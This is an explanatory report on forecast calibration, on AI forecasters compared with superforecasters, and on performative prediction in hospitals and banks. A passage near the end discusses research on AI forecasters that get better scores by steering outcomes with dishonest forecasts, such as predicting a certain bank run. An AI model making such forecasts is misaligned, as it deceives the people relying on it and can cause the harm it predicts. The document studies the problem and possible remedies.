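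Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, found signs of this error among trained analysts at a Canadian centre that assesses inventions. The analysts rated each idea on 37 attributes and could consult a large library of past reviews. They ranked 559 ideas well by their chance of reaching the market, but the probabilities implied by their ratings were too high overall and too extreme. Åstebro and Koehler argue that experts who focus on the individual case will overestimate rare outcomes and underestimate common ones. They also expect forecasts to be too extreme when the evidence is only weakly informative.

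This theory could explain both of the doctors' errors. They underestimated the chance of death within a month, which was common among the hospice patients (half died within 24 days), and overestimated the chance of pneumonia, which is uncommon among people with a cough. But Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that the doctors they studied seemed to use base rates correctly, so neglect of base rates probably isn't the whole explanation for the pneumonia overestimates.

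Feedback has the best support of the three, because calibration improved when experimenters changed the feedback. But the feedback has to show experts how their own probabilities compared with the outcomes, and many diagnoses provide no more of this feedback than a five-year forecast does.

### AI systems against human forecasters

AI forecasting systems combine one or more language models with software that searches for news and data. Two projects compare these systems with skilled people. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and the rest, called dataset questions, are based on regularly published figures such as share prices.

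In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives the p-values. Each is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, if the system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, made by Cassi AI, about 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These values are not good evidence that either side is better, but they do not prove that the two are equal. Cassi's system was also the first to score higher than the superforecasters on market questions, though only slightly.

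The forecasting website Metaculus compares its best human forecasters with AI bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within what chance would produce between equally good teams (two-sided p = 0.935). A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20 points.

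In the spring 2026 tournament, the professionals led the bots by 1.25 points. Metaculus's confidence interval ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots, so the result is consistent with a moderate difference in either direction.

Individual professionals still did better than individual bots in the summer. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, although professionals held only six of the top ten places, compared with nine in the spring. Adding more bots did not help, and a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question.

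In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported in August that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition. De Neufville works with a forecasting company that competes in these tournaments, and cautions that the Cup is less rigorous than a direct comparison. By November, Alexander (2026) considered it settled that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

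These results measure accuracy as a whole, so they cannot show that an AI system's 20% means 20%. Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate calibration from the rest of the Brier score. For yes-or-no questions the formula is:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates cases where the event is likely from cases where it isn't.

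Suppose it rains on 20 of 100 days. One forecaster says 20% every day. She is perfectly calibrated, but her resolution is zero and her Brier score is 0.16. Another says 60% on 40 days, 20 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 60, all of which are dry. Both his probabilities are ten points too high, so his calibration error is 0.01. But his resolution is 0.06, so his Brier score is 0.16 + 0.01 − 0.06 = 0.11, which is lower, and therefore better, than hers even though he is worse calibrated. An AI system could likewise match superforecasters despite being worse calibrated, if it found more information than they did.

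### Disputes over the comparison

The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their forecasts only once, in July 2024, whereas companies keep submitting new systems. The two groups have answered different questions, so the institute adjusts their scores for difficulty. Good Judgment also complained, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, written before the July announcement, that the superforecasters had to answer many questions under severe time pressure and could not work in teams. It sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, but the institute itself acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

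The old baseline also makes changes in the published scores hard to interpret. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) found that the superforecasters' score on market questions fell by 4.7 points, out of a possible 100, between April and August 2026. Their forecasts had not changed, but the scale had shifted because the pool of questions had become harder. Dominus also found that the particular questions the superforecasters had answered gave them almost no advantage. The Metaculus results, which do not depend on an old baseline, support roughly the same conclusion as ForecastBench.

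A more serious problem is that on market questions, ForecastBench shows the forecaster a recent price, which is itself a good forecast. Good Judgment points out that the predictions of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and that 26 of its 122 predictions matched the price exactly. After the July announcement, Good Judgment complained in *Not So Fast* that nobody had examined whether the leading systems' predictions also followed the prices this closely.

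Dominus measured how much the price helps. ForecastBench runs its own models on the same questions with and without it. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself as the forecast would have scored about 71. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so both seem to have added something beyond the price.

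The superforecasters had seen the market price too, so it did not give AI an unfair advantage over them. But it means the contest tests who can improve on a market, rather than who can forecast from scratch. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price the forecasters had seen. 442 entries did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because chance alone will make a few of 527 entries look good.

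Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Dominus argues that it is fair to judge them without the correction because others had singled out both before the analysis. Without it, their p-values were 0.004 and 0.017. But the superforecasters' result comes from only 57 market questions. Also, about half of all the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left little to forecast.

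Good results on ordinary questions may not carry over to other kinds. Alexander describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Both people and AI systems are also weak at forecasting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, during the year, and AI then solved one. One surprise is weak evidence against a 5% forecast, but Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which suggests poor calibration.

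### What happens at longer horizons

ForecastBench's questions have horizons from a week to ten years, but Good Judgment objects that those with known answers are mostly short-range. A new system joins the main rankings after 50 days, long before anyone can check its five-year forecasts. The July results therefore provide little evidence of how AI systems perform at long range.

Weather forecasts provide much more evidence, but only on a timescale of days. In the Weather Bureau's data, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies grew from 3 percentage points in the first forecast period to 5 in the third. The forecasters also gave high probabilities less often for later periods, as they should when they know less.

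Bickel and Kim point out that forecasts have to become less informative as the horizon lengthens, but that calibration need not get worse. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather on a particular day next year can give the usual frequency of rain. She will be well calibrated, but she won't help anyone choose a date for a picnic. The Weather Channel's forecasts behaved less neatly:

| Days ahead | Average forecast of rain | Observed frequency of rain |
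|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| 1 | 24.5% | 21.2% |
| 3 | 24.2% | 21.1% |
| 6 | 23.1% | 21.2% |
| 7 | 19.8% | 21.2% |
| 8 | 26.5% | 21.3% |
| 9 | 23.0% | 20.9% |

The average error was as large for same-day forecasts as for forecasts made eight days ahead, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Most of the forecasts made seven or more days ahead were about as accurate as using the usual frequency of rain as the forecast every time. They were also more extreme than the little information behind them justified. Eight days ahead, the Weather Channel gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times.

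The decline was due partly to the longer lead time and partly to a lack of human correction, because The Weather Channel's meteorologists rarely changed the computer's forecasts beyond six days. Bickel and Kim conclude that the meteorologists added considerable skill at shorter range, even though they also introduced the bias in the low probabilities.

In medicine, a longer horizon can expose an error that a short one hides, as it did with the kidney failure equation.

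## How a prediction can change the outcome it predicts

Many forecasts, unlike forecasts of rain, affect their own outcomes. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give two hospital examples in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. A forecast that a patient will probably die can be self-fulfilling if it leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient then dies. A forecast that a patient will soon be back in hospital may lead to extra care after discharge, and it is self-defeating if she then stays well at home.

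### Whether a public forecast can be right

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies, such as a rumour that a sound bank is failing, which makes customers withdraw their money until it does fail. Palacio-Vera points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) that these effects make it hard to test theories by their predictions. People acting on a prediction may make a false one come true or a correct one fail.

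Two papers from 1954 reached more hopeful conclusions. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices. Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where a published forecast may attract voters to the leader or to the underdog. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain the argument in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction can affect events only if it is made public. Let R(f) be the outcome when the public forecast is f. The forecast is correct if f = R(f), which makes f a fixed point of R.

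At least one fixed point exists if R is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. A graph of R shows why. It fits in a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 100%. The forecast is correct wherever the graph meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Any unbroken curve that runs from the left side of the square to the right side and stays inside the square must touch that diagonal.

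In the simplest case, the true probability of the event is a + b·f, where f is the forecast, a is the probability when the forecast is zero, and b measures how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. For a group of similar patients in intensive care, a might be 0.3 and b might be 0.5. If the forecast is that nobody will die, doctors treat everyone fully and 30% die. Every ten percentage points added to the forecast makes doctors withdraw treatment from more patients and adds five points to the death rate. A correct forecast has to satisfy f = 0.3 + 0.5f, so it is 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 60%. If a forecast of readmission is self-defeating, b is negative. With a = 0.3 and b = −0.5, the correct forecast is 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 20%.

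Knowing that a correct forecast exists does not help anyone find it. Palacio-Vera notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know exactly how people will respond, including how far they will believe her. In more realistic models, a correct forecast may not exist. Jordan (1980) studied a whole economy under uncertainty in *On the predictability of economic events* and found that a statistically correct public prediction may be impossible unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986) still held in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that most self-defeating predictions of social events have at least one correct alternative.

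There can also be several correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts the chance of a run on a bank. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast, so that

R(f) = f − 1.5 × (f − 0.1)(f − 0.6)(f − 0.9)

The newspaper could publish a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% and be right, but the bank would much prefer 10%.

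### Retraining a model on its own effects

In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues brought these ideas into machine learning and coined the term "performative prediction". Developers often retrain a forecasting model on recent outcomes to keep it up to date. If the model's forecasts influenced those outcomes, each new version is trained partly on the effects of the previous one.

In the theory, θ stands for a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its forecasts. When a hospital uses model θ, its patients and their outcomes follow D(θ), the distribution that the model induces. In the intensive care example, θ is a single number, the forecast f, and D(f) is a population in which a share 0.3 + 0.5f of the patients die.

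A loss function, such as the Brier score, measures how bad each forecast was. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average loss of model θ on the data that arise when the hospital uses model φ. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that arise from its own use:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model can count as best in two ways. It is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that the first one induces. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, where each model's risk is measured on the data that it would induce. A 60% forecast is stable in intensive care because 60% of the patients then die, and no other single figure fits those deaths better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data never contradict them, although another model might have a lower performative risk.

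Suppose the hospital trains its first model on records from before it used forecasts, when 30% of patients died, and that the death rate without a forecast is the same as with a forecast of zero. The hospital then retrains the model repeatedly, each time on the outcomes that followed the previous forecast. The table shows the results for this example and the readmission example.

| Version | Forecast of death | Resulting death rate | Forecast of readmission | Resulting readmission rate |
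|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% | 30% | 15% |
| 2 | 45% | 52.5% | 15% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 52.5% | 56.3% | 22.5% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 58.1% | 18.8% | 20.6% |
| Eventually | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The forecast of death rises towards 60%, while the forecast of readmission swings above and below 20% before it settles. Retraining makes both forecasts correct, but the death rate has risen from 30% to 60%, and the model's accuracy does not reveal this harm.

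Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always reaches a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β

Each constant has a simple meaning in the example:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how much the data change when the model changes. Formally, the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. Adding ten points to the forecast of death adds five to the death rate, so ε is 0.5, the size of b.
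- γ measures how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change. The Brier loss for one patient is (f − y)², where y is 1 if she dies and 0 if she survives. Its slope with respect to f is 2(f − y), which rises by 2 for each unit of f, so γ is 2.
- β limits how much that slope changes when the data change. The slope changes by 2 for each unit of y, so β is also 2.

The condition therefore holds, since 0.5 < 1. The proof shows that retraining any two models multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ. This factor is below 1 when the condition holds, so repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point. In the example the factor is 0.5, and the distance from 60% halves with each retraining, from 30 points to 15 and then 7.5.

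If the response is too strong, retraining may never settle. Suppose that when the forecast chance of a traffic jam is f, enough drivers avoid the road to make the actual chance 1 − f. A forecast of 50% would be correct. But if the first forecast is 30%, jams occur 70% of the time, and retraining changes the forecast to 70%. Jams then occur 30% of the time, and retraining changes the forecast back to 30%. Here ε is 1, so the condition fails.

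Even when retraining settles on a forecast, that forecast can depend on the first one. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% leads to a 47.6% chance of a run, and retraining eventually lowers the forecast to 10%. A first forecast of 70% leads to a 71.8% chance, and the forecast eventually rises to 90%. Retraining moves the forecast away from the correct value of 60% unless it starts exactly there.

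The theorem does not estimate how strongly doctors or bank customers respond to forecasts in practice. Records collected under one model cannot show this either, because measuring a response requires outcomes under at least two different forecasts.

### Why the Brier score stops rewarding honesty

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. If f is the forecast and p is the true probability once people have responded to it, the expected Brier score is

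p(1 − p) + (p − f)²

The p(1 − p) part is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows p, and the other part is the penalty for getting p wrong. If the forecast cannot affect p, the forecaster can reduce only the penalty, so she does best by reporting p. When her forecast does affect p, she can also reduce the uncertainty by pushing p toward 0 or 1.

In intensive care, the correct forecast of 60% has an expected loss of 0.24, all of it from uncertainty. A forecast of 100% raises the death rate to 80%, which reduces the uncertainty to 0.16 but adds a penalty of 0.04 for the forecast's error, so the expected loss is 0.20. The false forecast scores better than the correct one, although it leads to 20 more deaths per 100 patients. With these numbers, the performative risk simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1f, where f is the forecast. Every increase in the forecast therefore improves the score,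 which makes 100% the performatively optimal forecast even though the stable one is 60%.

For readmissions, the correct forecast of 20% has an expected loss of 0.16. A forecast of 27.5% lowers the true rate to 16.25% and the expected loss to about 0.149, the best possible score. Patients benefit from this exaggerated warning, but a hospital that used it to plan beds would set aside too many.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reduce performative risk. Learning means fitting the data as they are, and steering means changing the data to make them easier to predict. Old data show only what learning can achieve. Suppose a developer tests a 100% forecast of death on outcomes from a period when the hospital forecast 60%. The 40% who survived would each add a loss of 1, so the forecast's average loss would be 0.40 and it would look bad. Its advantage would appear only once the hospital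 used it. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that the data a model induces are enough to check that it is stable, but showing that it is optimal requires comparing it with every alternative on the data each would induce.

Forecasts that steer outcomes become a greater concern as more people rely on AI to make them. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, quotes the author Carissa Véliz as saying that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to put them there. Oesterheld and colleagues study the problem because some researchers have proposed building AI systems that only make predictions, which they think would be safer than systems that act. In their bank example, a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by predicting that a run is certain. That forecast makes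 the true probability of a run 94.6%, so the expected loss is 0.054. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would each be correct if made, but would have a higher expected loss of 0.09.

Other proper scoring rules have the same flaw. Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once she has made it, so an honest forecast is a fixed point. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a forecast between 0 and 100% that gets the best expected score is almost never honest. Under the Brier score, for example, a very small departure from an honest forecast adds almost no penalty for inaccuracy, because that penalty is the square of a small number. But the departure also changes how uncertain the outcome is, roughly in proportion to its size, so a small lie in the right direction nearly always improves the expected score.

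If an event either happens or doesn't, and the response is a straight line, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true probability by at most the size of b times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the readmission example, this limit is 0.5 × 22.5 points, or 11.25 points, which equals the gap between 27.5% and 16.25%. A forecaster with little influence therefore has little to gain from lying.

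Changing the scoring rule helps only in some cases. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a rule that makes the error as small as they like. But the rewards would have to vary enormously, perhaps from a few cents for accuracy near 50% to millions of dollars for accuracy near 67%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. In their simulations of 948 random responses with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

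These results apply to a forecaster who knows how people will respond and tries to maximize their score. Ordinary retraining instead fits the forecast to the previous round's outcomes, taking those outcomes as fixed, so the forecaster has no incentive to steer them. That is why retraining in intensive care leads to 60% rather than 100%. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that training an AI system this way would be safer. It would still not ensure a good outcome, since whether the bank survives could depend on the system's first forecast.

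### When no forecast is correct

If people respond to a forecast suddenly rather than gradually, there may be no correct forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified example from the covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, policy makers impose social distancing and the outbreak doesn't happen. If the forecast is 50% or lower, they do nothing and it happens. A forecast of 90% therefore makes the true probability zero, and a forecast of 10% makes it 100%. Every other forecast is also wrong, because the true probability drops from 100% to zero as soon as the forecast passes 50%.

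In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) shows that a forecaster can get around this problem by choosing among forecasts at random. Suppose she tosses a coin to decide whether to announce 50% or 51%. Over many occasions, her forecasts average 50.5% and outbreaks follow half the time, so the two forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated when grouped together. Perdomo proves that forecasters can learn rules of this kind from data even when a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump, and that the error shrinks about as fast as in ordinary machine learning.

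But such forecasts may be useless. In the outbreak example they are always close to 50%, so they do almost nothing to distinguish occasions with an outbreak from those without one. Perdomo also proves that a perfectly calibrated forecast can have the highest possible performative risk. If an event's probability always equals the forecast (a = 0 and b = 1), every forecast is correct, but forecasting 50% gives an expected loss of 0.25, the highest possible in this case, while forecasting zero or 100% gives no loss.

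Shortening a forecast's horizon can reduce its effect on the outcome. Boeken and colleagues cite a study of covid-19 forecasts for Germany and Poland in which researchers chose short horizons so that new public health measures would have little time to affect the results.

### Forecasting what would happen after each action

Boeken and colleagues' main remedy is to make a separate forecast for each action people might take. For example, the forecaster says that a large outbreak will occur without social distancing but not with it. Both statements remain correct whatever policy makers decide. Climate scientists similarly forecast global temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

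This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. If a frightening forecast also makes people stay at home before the government acts, forecasts based only on government policy may be wrong again, and the forecaster would need to include people's own behaviour among the conditions. Boeken and colleagues prove that, for someone who knows only which variables affect which, it is necessary as well as sufficient that the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. Otherwise, some possible pattern of responses would make every forecast wrong. They acknowledge that this requirement may be hard to justify in practice.

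A bank that forecasts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. To account for this, Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest forecasting the risk at each interest rate. But customers who know about the model may also change their finances to get a better forecast, which this approach does not address.

Even correct conditional forecasts can be only partly checked, because nobody observes the outcome of an action that nobody took. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from earlier work on decision making. In a medical version, treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B 25%, and doctors choose whichever has the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, doctors choose A, and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she says that A cures only 20%, doctors choose B, and her expected score improves to about 0.19, because B's results are easier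 to predict. Her forecast for B is accurate, and nobody discovers the lie about A because no patient receives A.

A forecaster may also gain by lying about the likely results of the action that people do take. Suppose doctors choose the treatment with the more predictable results only if she slightly misstates its cure rate. She may then score better than if she had told the truth. Boeken and colleagues use cases like this to prove that, apart from trivial rules such as a constant payment, no ordinary scoring rule rewards correct conditional forecasts in every situation, even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action people choose.

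They offer two solutions. The first applies when the client always takes the action that looks best. The client can then pay the forecaster mainly for the result and add a small bonus for accuracy. In the treatment example, the client could pay 1 for each cure and up to 0.2 for accuracy. The honest forecaster expects 0.50 from cures and the dishonest one 0.25, so even the full accuracy bonus could not make up the difference. A bonus that is too large might make lying worthwhile, so the client has to know in advance roughly how much better the best action is.

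The other way is to score only the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, leaving out the uncertainty that no forecaster could remove. In intensive care, a forecast of 60% would have an expected loss of zero and a forecast of 100% a loss of 0.04, so the honest forecast would again score better. This requires several outcomes under the same forecast and the same action, because nobody can infer the true probability from a single death or survival. A hospital with many similar patients could use this method, but it wouldn't work for an election, which happens only once. The method also can't test forecasts for actions that nobody takes, so testing every forecast would require taking each action at least some of the time.

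### What is different about a diagnosis

A diagnosis has b = 0 in the formula. If 30 of 100 women already have a tumour when they are scanned, then 30 have one whether the program's estimate is 10% or 90%. The correct estimate is 30%, which also gives the program its best Brier score. Perdomo makes a similar point about the information used in a forecast. A forecast of heart disease may change whether a patient develops it, but it cannot change how much she smoked before the forecast. Like her smoking history, the target of a diagnosis is a fact about the patient at time zero.

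Some forecasts also have b = 0, such as a rain forecast or a forecast of death that no doctor sees. The theory therefore separates predictions by whether people can respond to them in ways that change the outcome. People can do this for some forecasts but never for a diagnosis, because no response can change the past.

A diagnostic program can still affect the patients it assesses later. Fybish and Susnjak note that a triage system may change which patients come to a hospital, and that patients who want extra care may exaggerate their symptoms. Either effect could make a program less accurate over time. But neither changes whether a particular patient had the disease when the program assessed her.

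The program's estimate can change the label that the hospital records afterwards. Suppose doctors biopsy all 100 women if the estimate is high but only a random half if it is low, and record everyone without a biopsy as healthy. They will record 30 tumours after a high estimate and about 15 after a low one. The recorded rate depends on the program's output even though the true rate does not, so retraining the program on these records could produce the same kind of feedback as with a forecast.

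Better testing can correct those records. If doctors biopsied a random sample of the women regardless of the program's output, they would find that about 30% had tumours. But better records do not solve the problem for a forecast. Even if a hospital records every death in intensive care, the death rate will still be 60% after a forecast of 60% and 45% after a forecast of 30%. To find out how many patients would have survived with full treatment, doctors have to give some of them full treatment whatever the forecast.

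## Why accuracy measured after deployment can mislead

If doctors use a model's forecasts to choose treatments, a harmful model can look more accurate after deployment than it did before, and a beneficial one can look less accurate. A hospital can therefore be misled if it monitors the model by checking whether its forecasts are still accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out when each of these happens in a deliberately simple setting.

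### The radiotherapy example

In their main example, which is hypothetical, a cancer centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise giving it to fewer people, and the centre decides to keep it for those likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that uses how fast a tumour was growing before treatment to forecast the patient's chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients the treatment was helping.

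An invented example shows what happens to the AUROC. Suppose the centre sees 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survive six months, and the model forecasts exactly these figures. Without radiotherapy, survival stays at 60% for slow-growing tumours but falls to 20% for fast-growing ones.

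| Tumour | Survived, before | Died, before | Survived, after | Died, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Fast-growing | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 80 | 120 |

The AUROC is the share of all pairs of one survivor and one patient who died in which the survivor has the higher forecast, with ties counted as half. Before the change there are 10,000 pairs. The survivor has the higher forecast in 3,600 and the two tie in 4,800, so the AUROC is (3,600 + 2,400) ÷ 10,000, or 0.60. Afterwards there are 9,600 pairs. The survivor has the higher forecast in 4,800 and the two tie in 4,000, so the AUROC is (4,800 + 2,000) ÷ 9,600, or about 0.71.

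In the 2023 preprint of the paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that when a model gives only two different forecasts, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Here sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow tumours, which rises from 60% to 75%. Specificity is the share of deaths that occurred in patients with fast tumours, which rises from 60% to 67%.

Twenty more patients have died, all of whom already had the lower forecast. Tumour growth therefore separates survivors from non-survivors more sharply, which raises the AUROC even though the model has not changed.

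Doctors do use forecasts in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. This harms any patient whom the treatment would have helped, and the score's accuracy does not show whether there are such patients.

### When a higher AUROC means harm

The general result assumes that a single feature, such as tumour growth, divides patients into two groups, and that doctors either give a treatment or don't. It also assumes that doctors treated everyone or no one before deployment, that afterwards they treat only patients whose forecast is above a threshold, which could be 50% in the radiotherapy example, and that the mix of patients stays the same. The predicted outcome may be good, such as survival, in which case doctors treat people likely to do well,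 or bad, such as a heart attack, in which case they treat people at high risk.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC after deployment is at least as high as before. They call it harmful to a group if the group has worse outcomes under the new treatment policy than under the old one. A model can be self-fulfilling without harming anyone, because the AUROC also rises when patients who were already likely to do well do even better.

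The old policy treated both groups alike and the new one treats them differently, so treatment changes for exactly one group. The AUROC rises if the two groups' outcomes move further apart and falls if they move closer together. Anyone who knows which group's treatment changed can then work out whether its patients did better or worse:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Earlier policy | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
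|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do badly | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do badly | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

In the radiotherapy example, everyone received treatment before the model was deployed, and afterwards only patients predicted to do well received it. Only the outcomes of patients with a poor outlook can have changed, so if the gap between the two groups' outcomes has widened, the patients with a poor outlook must be doing worse.

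A preventive heart drug gives the opposite result. Suppose that without the drug, 100 people have a 10% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 30% risk. A hospital then gives the drug to the high-risk group, whose risk falls to 15%. This prevents 15 heart attacks, but the model's AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer together. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC might stop using it.

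Many treatments help everyone at least a little, and for these the direction in which the AUROC can move depends only on who gets the treatment. The AUROC cannot fall if the treatment goes to patients likely to do well, and it cannot rise if the treatment goes to patients likely to do badly. Either way, patients benefit if the new policy adds treatment and suffer if it takes treatment away. Checking whether anyone has lost the treatment is therefore more informative than measuring the AUROC.

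This is true however accurate the model was initially. Van Amsterdam and colleagues stress that even good results in external validation do not guarantee that a treatment policy based on the model will help patients.

They also ran simulations to see whether harmful self-fulfilling models require unusual conditions. They let the treatment change the odds of the outcome in one group by a factor of up to 2.5 in either direction, and let its effect differ between the groups by a similar factor. Even among treatments that helped on average, some policies harmed patients while the AUROC rose by more than 0.1. Such cases therefore don't require extreme treatment effects, but the simulations don't measure how common they are in hospitals.

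Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer their table as a way to look for past harm when a hospital has already deployed a model without testing its effect on patients. They do not recommend it for judging new models.

### What calibration reveals

Checking calibration does reveal the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model still forecasts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours when only 20% survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers assess calibration much less often than discrimination.

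They also prove a theorem about models that stay calibrated. For any group of patients, the change in the probability of the outcome is

change in outcome = (new treatment − old treatment) × treatment effect

where treatment is 1 if the group gets it and 0 if not, and the treatment effect is the probability of the outcome with treatment minus the probability without it. For patients with fast tumours, this gives (0 − 1) × (0.40 − 0.20), a fall of 20 percentage points.

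If a model is calibrated before deployment, its forecast for each group equals the probability of the outcome in that group. If the model is still calibrated afterwards, the same forecast equals the new probability, so the probability has not changed. Either the group's treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect on that group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

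That conclusion holds for the outcome the model forecasts, but patients may care about other things too. Suppose the cancer centre had instead stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with slow tumours. Survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, the model would have stayed calibrated, and 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not lengthen their lives.

In practice, developers usually respond to poor calibration by recalibrating the model, which means adjusting its forecasts to match recent outcomes. The model would then forecast 20% survival for fast tumours. That is still below the threshold, so these patients still get no radiotherapy, and 20 in every 100 still die who would have lived with it. But the forecasts are now correct, so developers no longer see the poor calibration that could have alerted them to the harm. The recalibrated model is stable under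 retraining but harmful. This does not contradict the theorem, because the model would have been wrong before deployment, when 40% survived.

The Brier score, for which lower is better, misses the harm too:

| Stage | AUROC | Forecast for fast tumours | Actual survival with fast tumours | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 0.60 | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Fast tumours untreated | 0.71 | 40% | 20% | 0.22 |
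| After recalibration | 0.71 | 20% | 20% | 0.20 |

The score improves even before recalibration, because survival is easier to predict when 20% of patients survive than when 40% do. After recalibration, every measure is at least as good as it was when all the patients got radiotherapy.

### Two feedback loops in intensive care

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both problems with hypothetical cases. The harmful case involves extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. ECMO uses a lot of resources and often causes complications, so a hospital might reasonably decide not to offer it to anyone with less than a 10% chance of survival.

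A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Because of this forecast, the hospital refuses ECMO to such patients from 2020 to 2025, and they die. When developers retrain the model on these deaths, its forecast falls to 0%. If 9% was the true survival rate with ECMO, nine of every 100 such patients die because of the policy, yet the new forecast is correct. ECMO may also improve in the meantime, but the hospital will not find out whether it works better for transplant patients, because none of them receive it.

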